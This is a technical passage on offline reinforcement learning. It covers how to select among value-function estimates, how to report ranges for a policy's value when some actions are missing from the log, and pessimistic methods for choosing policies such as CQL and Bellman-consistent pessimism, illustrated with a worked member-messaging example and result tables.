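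The method was tested on four Atari games, with 100 candidate functions for each log. Each candidate approximated the optimal values, because the aim was to find a good policy. A method's score was the average performance of the five policies it ranked highest, scaled so that 0 percent is the worst possible choice and 100 percent the best.

| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
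|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

The method took almost a week per log on six high-end graphics processors. FQE scored low partly because of its settings, which an analyst cannot tune in the same way. In a simulated task of balancing a bicycle, the three policies that FQE ranked highest had a performance of 0.24 with one set of settings and 0.88 with another.

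These results do not contradict the earlier ones. The robot simulators were deterministic, so squaring TD errors introduced no bias there, and the Bellman error failed as a guide because the data lacked coverage. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, discussed at the end of the previous section, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) computed everything exactly from known random environments, so sampling problems cannot explain their result either.

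Zitovsky and colleagues accept that the method needs coverage. Their guarantee assumes that every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $\psi$ of the data, and the bound on the value error grows as $1/\sqrt{\psi}$. The method also needs at least one candidate function with low Bellman error. In a small example where every candidate had a high Bellman error, the one with the lowest error led to a policy with a return of 0.185, while the best candidate's policy had a return of 0.953.

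Other methods avoid the extra regression by comparing candidates in pairs. BVFT, described earlier, groups state-action pairs across which each of the two candidates is roughly constant. Its error falls only as $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of records, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that BVFT mostly selected the same candidates as the squared TD error. A likely reason is that 3,200 records were too few for the groups. If every record is alone in its group, the group average is just that record's own target, which is what the squared TD error uses.

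Liu and colleagues propose a method called LSTD-Tournament. For each candidate $Q_i$, it multiplies the TD errors by the values of some candidate $Q_k$ and averages over the log. The score is the largest result in absolute value,

$$\max_k \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',a')\big)\Big|,$$

and the candidate with the lowest score wins. The TD error is not squared, so the noise in the next state averages out. The true function therefore scores zero with unlimited data. In the double-sampling example, the squared TD error prefers the function that values the policy at 3.64 to the true one. On the records of go and $x$, LSTD-Tournament gives that function a score of 0.26 and the true one zero, so it chooses correctly.

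In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) changed the multiplier to the difference $Q_i - Q_k$. If $Q_k$ is the true function, this difference is exactly the value error of $Q_i$, which makes a large value error easier to detect. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation, also subtracts a penalty that limits the influence of poor comparators when no candidate is exactly right. The table shows the mean absolute error in the policy's value after selection with 3,200 records. The Hopper errors are in units of reward. The errors in the last column, from a benchmark of four simulated robots, are fractions of the range between the reference policies' values.

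| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Both tournament methods clearly beat the squared TD error, but poor coverage roughly tripled their errors on Hopper. On the four robots they were off by almost 60 percent of the range between the policies, too much to rank most of them. The methods could only choose among 60 FQE fits, so part of this error may come from the fits themselves.

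All these methods compare candidates only at recorded pairs. In the running example without $x$, the functions that value the policy at 1.82, 5.91, 6.90 and 10 all have zero Bellman error on the log, so with unlimited data every criterion except the squared TD error gives them the same score. The squared TD error differs between them only because of its noise term, and it is lowest for the function that values the policy at 10 because that function gives A and B the same value. The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament doesn't cover this case because it requires a matrix built from each pair of candidates to be invertible, and that matrix is not invertible when both candidates satisfy every logged equation.

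## Reporting a range when the data leave the value open

When several functions fit the log equally well, an analyst can still report the lowest and highest policy values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Economists call this partial identification. In 1990, Charles Manski derived such bounds for treatment effects, assuming only that outcomes lie between known limits.

A range is sharp if every value in it is the policy's value in some environment consistent with the data and the assumptions. Only new data or a stronger assumption can narrow a sharp range. In the running example, the range from 1.82 to 10 is sharp if the analyst knows nothing about action $x$ except that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

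### Computing the range

With a separate value for each state-action pair, the calculation has five steps.

1. Follow the policy's moves from the starting states and list the missing pairs that it reaches.
2. Give each missing pair a lowest and a highest possible value. In the example these are 0 and 10.
3. Solve the Bellman equations at the observed pairs twice, once with every missing pair at its lowest value and once with every missing pair at its highest. These solutions are the extremes because raising the value of a missing pair never lowers the value of the policy. If an assumption ties several unknown values together, the analyst has to search for the extremes under that constraint.
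4. Estimate the sampling error at each end and add it separately.
5. Change one assumption at a time and repeat, to find out which one sets the width.

Suppose now that the target policy takes $x$ in state B only with probability $p$, and otherwise takes the recorded action $y$. With $z$ again standing for the value of $(B,x)$, the equations at the observed pairs give

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1 + 0.45\,p\,z}{0.145 + 0.405\,p}.$$

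| Probability of $x$ in B | Range if $x$ can lead anywhere | Range if A and B are the only states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 to 10 | 1.82 to 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.39 to 7.82 | 6.69 to 7.21 |
| 0.01 | 6.71 to 7.01 | 6.88 to 6.93 |

The lowest value in the middle column comes from an environment in which a message makes a quiet member close the account. The last column excludes this environment by assuming that no third state exists. For $p = 0.1$, this assumption removes almost 80 percent of the range's width, because a member who ignores a message stays in B, where the policy usually takes $y$ and the member comes back. For $p = 1$, it makes no difference, because a policy that always takes $x$ can be stuck in B forever.

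An assumption about the two actions can narrow the range even at $p = 1$. If the values of $x$ and $y$ in state B differ by at most 0.5, the policy's value lies between 5.34 and 8.45. The assumption confines the value of $(B,x)$ to an interval of width 1 around that of $(B,y)$, but the range for the policy's value is 3.1 wide because the difference accumulates over every visit to B.

Sampling error needs separate treatment because it is the only part of the range's width that shrinks with more records. Suppose the transition probabilities from A come from 1,000 records. At $p = 0.1$, the standard error is about 0.08 at the lower end and 0.04 at the upper end. The true value cannot be near both ends, so a one-sided 5 percent margin at each end is enough for 95 percent confidence, and it widens the range to 5.26 to 7.88. With a million records the margins almost vanish, but the range is still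 5.39 to 7.82.

### The extremes over a version space

In large problems the analyst works with a function class and cannot list the unknown values one by one. The version space is the set of functions in the class that the data do not rule out. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

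where $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ is the estimated mean squared Bellman error on the log, after subtracting the noise from random next states. The lowest and highest values of $J_f(\pi)$ in this set form the range, which contains the true value whenever $Q^\pi$ is in the set.

This method requires realizability but not Bellman completeness, as Jiang and Xie explain. The noise estimate for each candidate comes from a second function in the class, fitted to the same targets, as in the earlier bound for BRM. For $Q^\pi$, the best predictor of the targets is $Q^\pi$ itself, so the estimated error is close to zero and $Q^\pi$ stays in the set. If the class lacks the best predictor for some other candidate, the noise estimate is too large and the estimated Bellman error too small. A wrong candidate may then stay in the set, which makes the range wider than necessary but still valid.

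Whether the range shrinks with more data depends on coverage. In the table, the policy always takes $x$, which acts like $y$, and $(A,\text{go})$ makes up 60 percent of the log. The class contains every function with values from 0 to 10, and the version space contains those with a mean squared Bellman error of at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, the last column corresponds to 100 times as many records as the middle one.

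| Share of $x$ in the log | Range at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Range at $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.48 to 7.32 | 6.85 to 6.94 |
| 0.1% | 3.78 to 10 | 6.58 to 7.21 |
| 0 | 1.74 to 10 | 1.81 to 10 |

With a share of 0.1 percent, the first range is nearly as uninformative as the one without any $x$, but it narrows as the log grows. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by recomputing the range on a random quarter of the log. The width due to sampling should roughly double, while the width due to missing pairs should hardly change.

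The threshold is difficult to choose. If it is too small, it can exclude $Q^\pi$ and make the range wrong. For a single policy, Xie and colleagues prove their guarantee with a threshold of $139\,V_{\max}^2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$ plus a term for how closely the class approximates $Q^\pi$, which the analyst would have to know. With 1,000 candidate functions, values up to 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing the first term to 0.001 takes about 138 million records. In practice, the analyst will use a smaller threshold, chosen by judgement.

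Finding the extremes of the range is a convex quadratic program for linear classes, but for neural networks it requires minimising over one network while maximising over another, which is hard to tune. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions use updates like those of FQE instead and lose the guarantee.

The same idea works with models of the environment. The analyst keeps every candidate set of transition probabilities that fits the log almost as well as the best one and computes the policy's value under each. If the candidate models have no states besides A and B, this gives the narrower ranges in the first table.

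### The minimax value interval

Importance weights offer another way to build a range for long decision sequences. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, combine a function $q$, which stands in for $Q^\pi$, with a weight function $w$, which stands in for the ratio of the policy's occupancy to each pair's share of the data. They define

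$$L(w,q) = q(s_0,\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,\big(r + \gamma\, q(s',\pi) - q(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $q$ over the policy's actions in $s$, and occupancies count discounted visits without the factor $1-\gamma$. If $q$ is $Q^\pi$, the expression in the inner brackets averages to zero at every pair, so $L$ equals $J(\pi)$ for any weights. If the weights are the true ratios, $L$ equals $J(\pi)$ for any $q$ by the telescoping identity.

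Suppose that a class $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^\pi$. For any $w$, the policy's value then lies between the smallest and largest values of $L(w,q)$ over $\mathcal{Q}$. The analyst can search a class $\mathcal{W}$ for the weights that give the tightest bounds:

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} L(w,q) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} L(w,q).$$

In the running example with $p = 1$, let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain all functions with values from 0 to 10 and $\mathcal{W}$ all non-negative weights. The records of $y$ get weight zero, since the policy never takes $y$. Writing $\omega$ for the weight of $(A,\text{go})$ times its share of the data,

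$$L = \omega + (1 - 0.55\,\omega)\,q(A,\text{go}) + 0.45\,\omega\,q(B,x).$$

Setting $\omega = 1/0.55$ removes the unknown $q(A,\text{go})$ and leaves $L = 1.82 + 0.82\,q(B,x)$, the formula derived earlier from the Bellman equations, so the interval is 1.82 to 10. This $\omega$ is the discounted number of visits to A before the policy first reaches B.

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^\pi$, the interval is valid, and its width measures how far $\mathcal{W}$ is from containing the true ratios. The interval would be 0 to 10 if $\mathcal{W}$ could only give all records equal weight. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains the true ratios, the width instead measures how far $\mathcal{Q}$ is from containing $Q^\pi$, and the two bounds swap places. For convex classes, if at least one class contains its true function, the analyst can compute both bounds and take the smaller as the lower end without knowing which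 class it is.

This protection disappears when the policy reaches a missing pair. Computing the true ratio there would require dividing by zero, so no class $\mathcal{W}$ can contain it, and the interval is guaranteed to contain the true value only if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^\pi$. For example, with the earlier one-parameter class and a feature of 0.2 for $(B,x)$, the interval shrinks to the single number 2.17, even if the true value is 6.90.

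Jiang and Huang tested the interval on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with logs of 200 runs and neural networks for both classes. As expected from their theory, the bounds swapped places when the network for $q$ was small. The interval was much narrower than one derived from an earlier method, but with little data it often missed the true value, because the theory does not account for sampling error. When they recomputed the interval on resampled logs and widened it accordingly, it became moderately longer and always contained the true value. They warn that the width may not go to zero as the log grows and that an analyst cannot verify the assumption about the classes.

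If a single number is needed, Jiang and Huang suggest the midpoint of the range. In the running example the midpoint is 5.91, which is off by at most 4.09. This is the same limit found in the earlier comparison of two environments with the same log.

### Smoothness bounds for one-step decisions

A range can be much narrower if similar cases have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) develop this idea in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* for one-step decisions, where an action affects the immediate outcome but not later states. An example is choosing which news article to show a visitor, if the choice does not influence future visits.

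They split the policy's value into a part from cases where the logging rule could have taken the same action and a part from cases where it never would. Reweighting the records gives an estimate of the first part. For the second, they assume that the average outcome $m(x)$ of an action for a person with characteristics $x$ satisfies

$$|m(x_1) - m(x_2)| \le L\, d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ is a distance between people and $L$ limits how quickly the outcome can change. If the outcomes also lie between 0 and 1, setting $L$ to infinity gives bounds of Manski's type.

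For example, suppose $L = 0.2$ and the log shows a click rate of 8 percent for visitors at 0.3 on some scale and 6 percent for visitors at 0.5. Visitors at 0.4 never saw the article. Their rate must be between 6 and 10 percent based on the first group and between 4 and 8 percent based on the second, so it must be between 6 and 8 percent.

In general, the lower bound for an unrecorded person $i$ is the largest value of $\hat m(X_j) - L\,d(X_i,X_j)$ over all recorded people $j$, where $\hat m$ is a model fitted to the recorded outcomes. Unrecorded people never tighten each other's bounds, because the distance to a recorded person through an unrecorded one is never shorter than the direct distance. The analyst therefore doesn't need to solve a linear program with a constraint for every pair of people. The bounds converge to the sharp range, which even infinite data from the same logging rule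 could not narrow without another assumption.

Khan and colleagues applied the method to one hour of visits to the Yahoo! front page in May 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. They kept only some of the 16,628 records to simulate a more selective logging rule, under which visitors who scored at most 0.5 on one characteristic saw only articles from the more promising half, while everyone else could see any article. They then evaluated policies with a lower cut-off, which show all articles to some visitors who saw only the promising ones under the simulated rule.

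| Cut-off of the evaluated policy | Records affected by missing actions | Reduction in width compared with bounds from the 0–1 limits alone, at $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

Filling in the missing outcomes with the fitted model overestimated the policies' values. For larger $L$, the ranges consistently overlapped with the confidence intervals computed from the original random data.

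The data can show that $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. In a second test, the researchers turned a dataset for classifying yeast proteins into a decision problem. At $L = 1$ and samples of 3,000 or more, the fitted outcomes always changed faster than the assumption allowed, so no valid range existed. At $L = 3$ and 10,000 records, the range covered the true value in 97 percent of trials, allowing an error of 0.01. However, the outcome may change faster among the unrecorded cases than the recorded ones, so the researchers advise against fixing $L$ in advance. The analyst can instead ask how large $L$ can be before the conclusion changes. In the Yahoo! data, the policy with a cut-off of 0.30 is sure to reach a click rate of 4.5 percent as long as $L$ is at most 0.5.

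Sampling error is harder to handle with smoothness bounds than with fixed limits on the outcomes. In the yeast test, even the range that used only the 0–1 limits covered the true value in 75 percent of trials with 1,000 records. Standard confidence intervals exist for that range, but the smoothness bounds converge too slowly for the same methods to work. With five characteristics, halving the typical error in a smoothness bound takes about 128 times as much data.

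The method also cannot be used if nobody in the log received the action, as with $x$ in the running example, because it compares people who received the same action. The earlier assumption that $x$ and $y$ differ by at most 0.5 instead compares two actions in the same state. For decisions with long-term effects, the analyst needs either a version space, the minimax interval, or direct bounds on the missing values.

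### Which missing pair to sample next

An analyst who can collect a few more records can use the range to decide where they would help most. A missing state-action pair adds more to the range's width when its own value is more uncertain and when the policy's value depends on it more strongly.

Suppose the target policy always takes $x$ in state B, and the analyst assumes that $x$ and $y$ differ by at most 0.5. In state A, the policy now takes go with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends a weekly digest. The old rule never sent the digest and nothing else is known about it, so its value can be anything from 0 to 10. The policy's value then lies between 3.92 and 8.86.

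| Missing pair | Effect of one unit on the policy's value | Width of the unknown value | Contribution to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ in B | 2.28 | 1 | 2.28 |
| Digest in A | 0.27 | 10 | 2.66 |

The digest contributes more to the range than $x$ does because the analyst knows much less about the digest. The policy takes $x$ far more often, so ranking by occupancy alone would put $x$ first. The contributions add up to the full width of 4.94, so dividing each by the cost of collecting the corresponding records gives a reasonable order in which to collect them.

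The effect in the second column comes from the well-recorded transitions and the stated assumptions. Xie and colleagues make a similar split for analysts who use a function class, dividing the gap between the highest and lowest functions in the version space into a part that shrinks with more records and a part from state-action pairs outside the data. Each pair outside the data contributes the policy's occupancy there times the disagreement that starts there, which is the gap between the two functions at the pair minus the discounted gap one step later. If the functions agree at a missing pair and afterwards, the pair contributes nothing, however often the policy visits it.

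New records may narrow the range less than the ranking suggests. If the digest leads back to A, a modest number of records will determine its value. But if it leads to a state the log has never contained, the records only show the immediate reward, and the value of that state remains unknown. The width for the digest then falls only from 10 to 9.

An analyst who wants to find a better policy can try the one whose range has the highest upper end. Jiang and Huang prove that such a policy is either close in value to the best policy whose Q-function is in the class or visits pairs that no weighting in $\mathcal{W}$ can represent. In the running example, this means testing $x$, whose upper end of 10 exceeds the known value of 6.90 for $y$. In Jiang and Huang's experiments, this rule led to useful exploration only in some cases. When a policy must work without further trials, choosing the one with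 the highest lower end is more suitable.

### When the range is too wide to use

A decision-maker may object that a range such as 1.82 to 10 is useless, and the problem gets worse with longer horizons. If the discount factor in the running example is 0.99 instead of 0.9, values can reach 100. Even if we assume that $x$ and $y$ differ by at most 0.5, the range is still 50 to 83.

One reply is that the width of the range is itself a finding. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of methods that reweight data from one process to study another, treats partial identification as the correct form of answer when the data do not cover the target. On this view, reporting a bound as a point estimate is a mistake, and an analyst would make it by reporting FQE's 1.82 for the running example.

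A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If a policy must have a value of at least 5, the policy that takes $x$ with probability 0.1 qualifies because its range starts at 5.39, but the policy that always takes $x$ might not.

The analyst can also evaluate a different policy. The survey describes work by Noveen Sachdeva and colleagues on one-step decisions, which compares restricting the available actions, restricting the class of policies and extrapolating the rewards. The first two options replace the original question with one that the analyst can answer from the data. In the running example, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.01 reduces the width of the range from 8.18 to 0.30, but the range is then for a policy that almost never messages a quiet member.

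Another option is to add an assumption that gives a point estimate. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) does this for one-step decisions, using information recorded at an earlier time. Quiet members never receive messages under the old rule, but some members who were in the same state a week ago are active today and do receive them. Weights can therefore be computed from last week's state even where they cannot be computed from today's. The estimate is unbiased if the error of the fitted reward model depends only on last week's state and the action, not on today's state. For messages, the model's error must be the same for active and quiet members who were in the same state a week ago. This can be tested in the log among members who received messages, but the log contains no outcome of a message to a quiet member.

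## Choosing a policy when some actions were never tried

Most analysts evaluate policies to pick a good one, but a policy with an overestimated value is more likely to be picked. The estimated value of the chosen policy therefore tends to be too high, even if the errors across all policies average to zero.

### How maximising selects errors

The Q-function of the best policy, written $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

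$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The Bellman optimality equation differs from the equation for a fixed policy only in using the best next action instead of the policy's own. Fitted Q-iteration solves it in rounds, as FQE does, with $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')$ as the regression target. The maximum runs over every available action, whether or not the log contains it.

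Suppose the analyst in the running example considers ten differently worded messages for quiet members, none of which the old rule ever sent. All ten actually have the same effect as holding back, so each has a value of 6.21. A network estimates the ten values with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimate for a policy that always sends the third message is right on average. But the largest of the ten estimates averages 7.75, because it is the one with the largest error. The target for $(A,\text{go})$ contains this maximum, so that pair's estimated value rises from 6.90 to 8.16, although the log describes the pair perfectly. The error then spreads to $(B,y)$, whose target contains the value of A.

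In 2019, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this problem extrapolation error. A program that learns by acting can correct such an error by trying the overrated action and recording what follows, which is impossible with a fixed log.

Their experiments used the simulated hopping robot and an algorithm called DDPG, which trains one network to estimate values and a second to choose the actions with the highest estimates. They trained it on three kinds of data, each from a million steps:

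- a diverse dataset, which another DDPG agent had collected with a lot of random noise in its actions;
- the data of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on identical records;
- the records of an expert policy.

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The gap appeared in every trial even when both agents trained on identical records with the same algorithm. When trained on the expert's records, the offline agent soon switched from the expert's actions to unrecorded ones with higher estimates. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on one policy's records did worse than that policy. Later methods deal with missing actions in some way, but these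 results show what happens if a method does not.

### Guaranteed return and worst-case regret

In the running example, with $x$ as the only unrecorded action and $z$ as its value, the optimality equation at the observed pairs is

$$Q(A,\text{go}) = 1 + 0.45\,Q(A,\text{go}) + 0.45\,\max\{z,\, Q(B,y)\}, \qquad Q(B,y) = 0.9\,Q(A,\text{go}).$$

If $z$ is at most 6.21, the maximum is the value of $y$ and the solution is 6.90. If $z$ is larger, the solution is $1.82 + 0.82z$, which can be as high as 10. The best achievable value is therefore at least 6.90, because the analyst can always choose $y$, and at most 10. This range does not show which action achieves it.

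Choosing $y$ guarantees 6.90, while choosing $x$ may give only 1.82, so an analyst who wants the highest guaranteed return picks $y$. The analyst could instead compare the choices by regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one in the same environment. The regret of $y$ is largest when $x$ is worth 10, and the regret of $x$ when $x$ is worth 1.82.

A third option is to randomize once per member so that a share $q$ of them get $x$ throughout. The regret is then $3.10(1-q)$ if $x$ is worth 10 and $5.08q$ if it is worth 1.82. The larger of the two is smallest at $q = 0.38$, where they are equal.

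| Choice in state B | Guaranteed return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ for everyone | 6.90 | 3.10 |
| $x$ for everyone | 1.82 | 5.08 |
| $x$ for 38% of members | 4.97 | 1.93 |

The two criteria therefore lead to different choices from the same log. Guaranteed return favours $y$ whenever $x$ might be even slightly worse, however much better $x$ might be. If $x$ were known to be worth between 6.80 and 10, guaranteed return would still favour $y$, while worst-case regret would favour $x$ for 97 percent of members. Regret counts a missed gain as heavily as an equal loss, which may be acceptable for notifications but is harder to justify for a clinic that has a treatment known to work. Neither criterion accounts for the value of the data on $x$ that a trial on some members would produce.

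### Maximising the guaranteed value

Xie and colleagues turn the first criterion into a general method, Bellman-consistent pessimism. For each candidate policy $\pi$ in a set $\Pi$, let $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ be its version space, the functions whose Bellman error on the log is small enough. The method then chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi),$$

where $f(s_0,\pi)$ is the value that $f$ gives the policy at the starting state. In other words, it ranks policies by the lower ends of their ranges.

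The proof compares $\hat\pi$ with any other candidate $\pi$. It assumes that each version space contains the true Q-function of its policy.

1. The true value of $\pi$ is at most the upper end of its range, and the true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least the lower end of its own. The loss $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$ is therefore at most the difference between these two ends.
2. The method chose $\hat\pi$ because its lower end is the highest. Replacing that lower end with the lower end of $\pi$ can only increase the bound. The loss is then at most the width of the range of $\pi$:

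$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi) - \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

3. By the telescoping identity, the width depends only on the Bellman errors of the two extreme functions under the occupancy of $\pi$. Those errors are small on the log, so the width is small if the log covers $\pi$.

The coverage of $\hat\pi$ dropped out in the second step. If the log covers the best policy, $\hat\pi$ is almost as good as the best policy, even if the log covers most other candidates badly. The same guarantee for the policy with the highest ordinary estimate would require the log to cover every candidate.

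In the running example, the range for $y$ has width zero, so the theorem guarantees that the chosen policy is worth at least 6.90. The range for $x$ has width 8.18, so the theorem allows a loss of 8.18 compared with $x$, although the actual loss can't exceed 3.10. If the data come from running a behaviour policy in $\Pi$, the log covers that policy, so the method returns a policy at least about as good as the one already in use.

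Searching many policies requires little extra data, because the required number of records grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidate functions and a 5 percent chance of failure, going from one policy to 1,000 multiplies the required number of records by about 1.7.

This method needs stronger assumptions, because the function class must contain, at least approximately, the Q-function of every candidate policy and must satisfy Bellman completeness for every candidate. It also takes too much computation for large problems, since it has to find the lower end for each policy. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a version that alternates between a pessimistic fit for the current policy and a small shift towards actions with higher fitted values. In its general guarantee, the error falls as $n^{-1/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes 32 times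 as much data instead of four. Xie and colleagues left benchmark tests to future work.

### Penalties at each pair

An older approach lowers the value of each state-action pair separately. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why with a single choice between actions. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.5 and 1,000 records, while ten others have an average reward of 0 and one record each, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each of the ten has a 31 percent chance of showing a reward above 0.5, so picking the highest average selects one of them about 97 percent of the time. Subtracting $3/\sqrt{N}$ from the average of an action with $N$ records lowers the averages of the ten by 3 each and that of the good action by only 0.09, which reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 0.3 percent.

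For decisions over several steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step they estimate the Bellman target from the data, subtract a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$, cut off any value below zero, and choose the action with the highest result. The penalty has to be at least as large as the estimation error at every pair. Their theorem then says that the loss compared with the best policy is at most

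$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

the total penalty along the best policy's path, counted twice. After the subtraction, a fitted value is never above its target and at most $2\Gamma$ below it. A favourable error can therefore no longer attract the policy, and the remaining loss comes from undervaluing the best policy's own actions.

In a table, an unrecorded pair needs a penalty as large as the whole range of values, so $x$ gets the value 0 and the method chooses $y$. With a linear class, the penalty depends on how well the recorded features cover the pair's features, so an unrecorded pair may need only a small one. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in a linear MDP, but their guarantee assumes that the features are right for the unrecorded pairs.

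Penalising each state-action pair separately can be more pessimistic than the data require. Suppose a policy starts with equal probability at two pairs whose values are $5+\theta$ and $5-\theta$, where $\theta$ is unknown and between −1 and 1. The policy's value is 5 for every allowed $\theta$. But minimising each pair's value separately gives 4 for both, and so an average of 4, even though no single $\theta$ makes both values 4. Bellman-consistent pessimism avoids this problem because it minimises the policy's value over whole functions.

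### Conservative Q-learning and staying near the log

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires no estimate of uncertainty. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its loss as half the squared Bellman error on the log plus

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

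This term lowers the values of the actions that the learned policy prefers and raises the values of the logged ones. In a table, with a frozen copy for the target, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. In the running example the behaviour policy never takes $x$, so the loss pushes the value of $x$ down without limit for as long as the learned policy takes it. The learned policy then switches to $y$, for which both probabilities are 1. The deduction disappears, and CQL values the policy correctly at 6.90.

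Actions that appear only rarely in the log are more of a problem. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy that always takes an action with a 10 percent share in its state loses 9 points there, almost the whole range of possible values. With a 1 percent share, it loses 99. The deduction depends only on the ratio of probabilities, so it is the same whether the log holds ten records of the action or ten million. An analyst can reduce $\alpha$ as the log grows, but the same $\alpha$ applies to every state-action pair.

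Other methods restrict the policy instead of the values. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a model to generate actions that resemble the logged ones in a given state, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, the tabular version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. TD3+BC, a simpler method from 2021, adds a term to the policy's training objective that rewards copying the logged actions. These methods still rely on the network's estimates for unrecorded actions, but they assume the estimates are trustworthy only near the data.

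Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses the value of an unlogged action in training. It computes its targets from logged actions, then trains a policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones that did better than average.

| Method | What it does with the missing value of $x$ |
|---|---|
| Bellman-consistent pessimism | Uses the lowest value that the log and the class allow |
| Penalty at each pair | Uses the estimate minus its largest possible error |
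| CQL | Lowers it until the policy stops taking $x$ |
| BCQ, TD3+BC | Uses the network's estimate, but only for actions near the logged ones |
| IQL | Never uses it |

When each state-action pair has its own value, all of these methods lead to $y$ in the running example. Their agreement is not evidence that $y$ is better, because each method is designed to favor actions that appear in the log.

### Knowing the best values without knowing what to do

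The guarantee of Xie and colleagues assumes that the class contains the Q-function of every candidate policy. CQL and Q-learning are often used with the weaker assumption that the class contains $Q^*$. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) use a three-step environment to prove that this weaker assumption is not enough, even if the log covers the best policy and Bellman completeness holds for the optimality equation.

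1. At the start there are two actions, $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group 1. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small, and leads to a random state in group 2. The learner knows neither which action is which nor which states belong to which group.
2. Each of these middle states has one action, which pays nothing. It leads to a final state $F_1$ from group 1 and to $F_2$ from group 2.
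3. The final states have three actions: safe, left and right. Safe pays 0 in $F_1$ and 1 in $F_2$. One of left and right pays 1 in $F_1$ and 0 in $F_2$, and the other pays −2 in both.

The log contains $u$ and $v$ equally often and all the middle states equally often, but in the final states it contains only the safe action. The best policy goes to group 2 and then takes the safe action, which gives it a value of $1.5+\Delta$. The log covers this policy well, with a coverage coefficient of 2.

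Under $Q^*$, every middle state has an optimal value of 1, in group 2 because safe gives a reward of 1 and in group 1 because either left or right does. $Q^*$ therefore does not indicate which group a state is in. It can vary only in which of $u$ and $v$ has value $1.5+\Delta$ instead of 1.5, and in which of left and right gives a reward of −2. A class of four functions covers every case, and this class is Bellman complete.

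Confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ normally loses only $\Delta$, but here it loses about 1. The inferior first action is worth 1.5 only if the learner then chooses correctly between left and right, and the log contains neither. A learner who reaches $F_1$ has to play safe and ends up with a total of 0.5. Guessing between $u$ and $v$ therefore loses about 0.5 on average.

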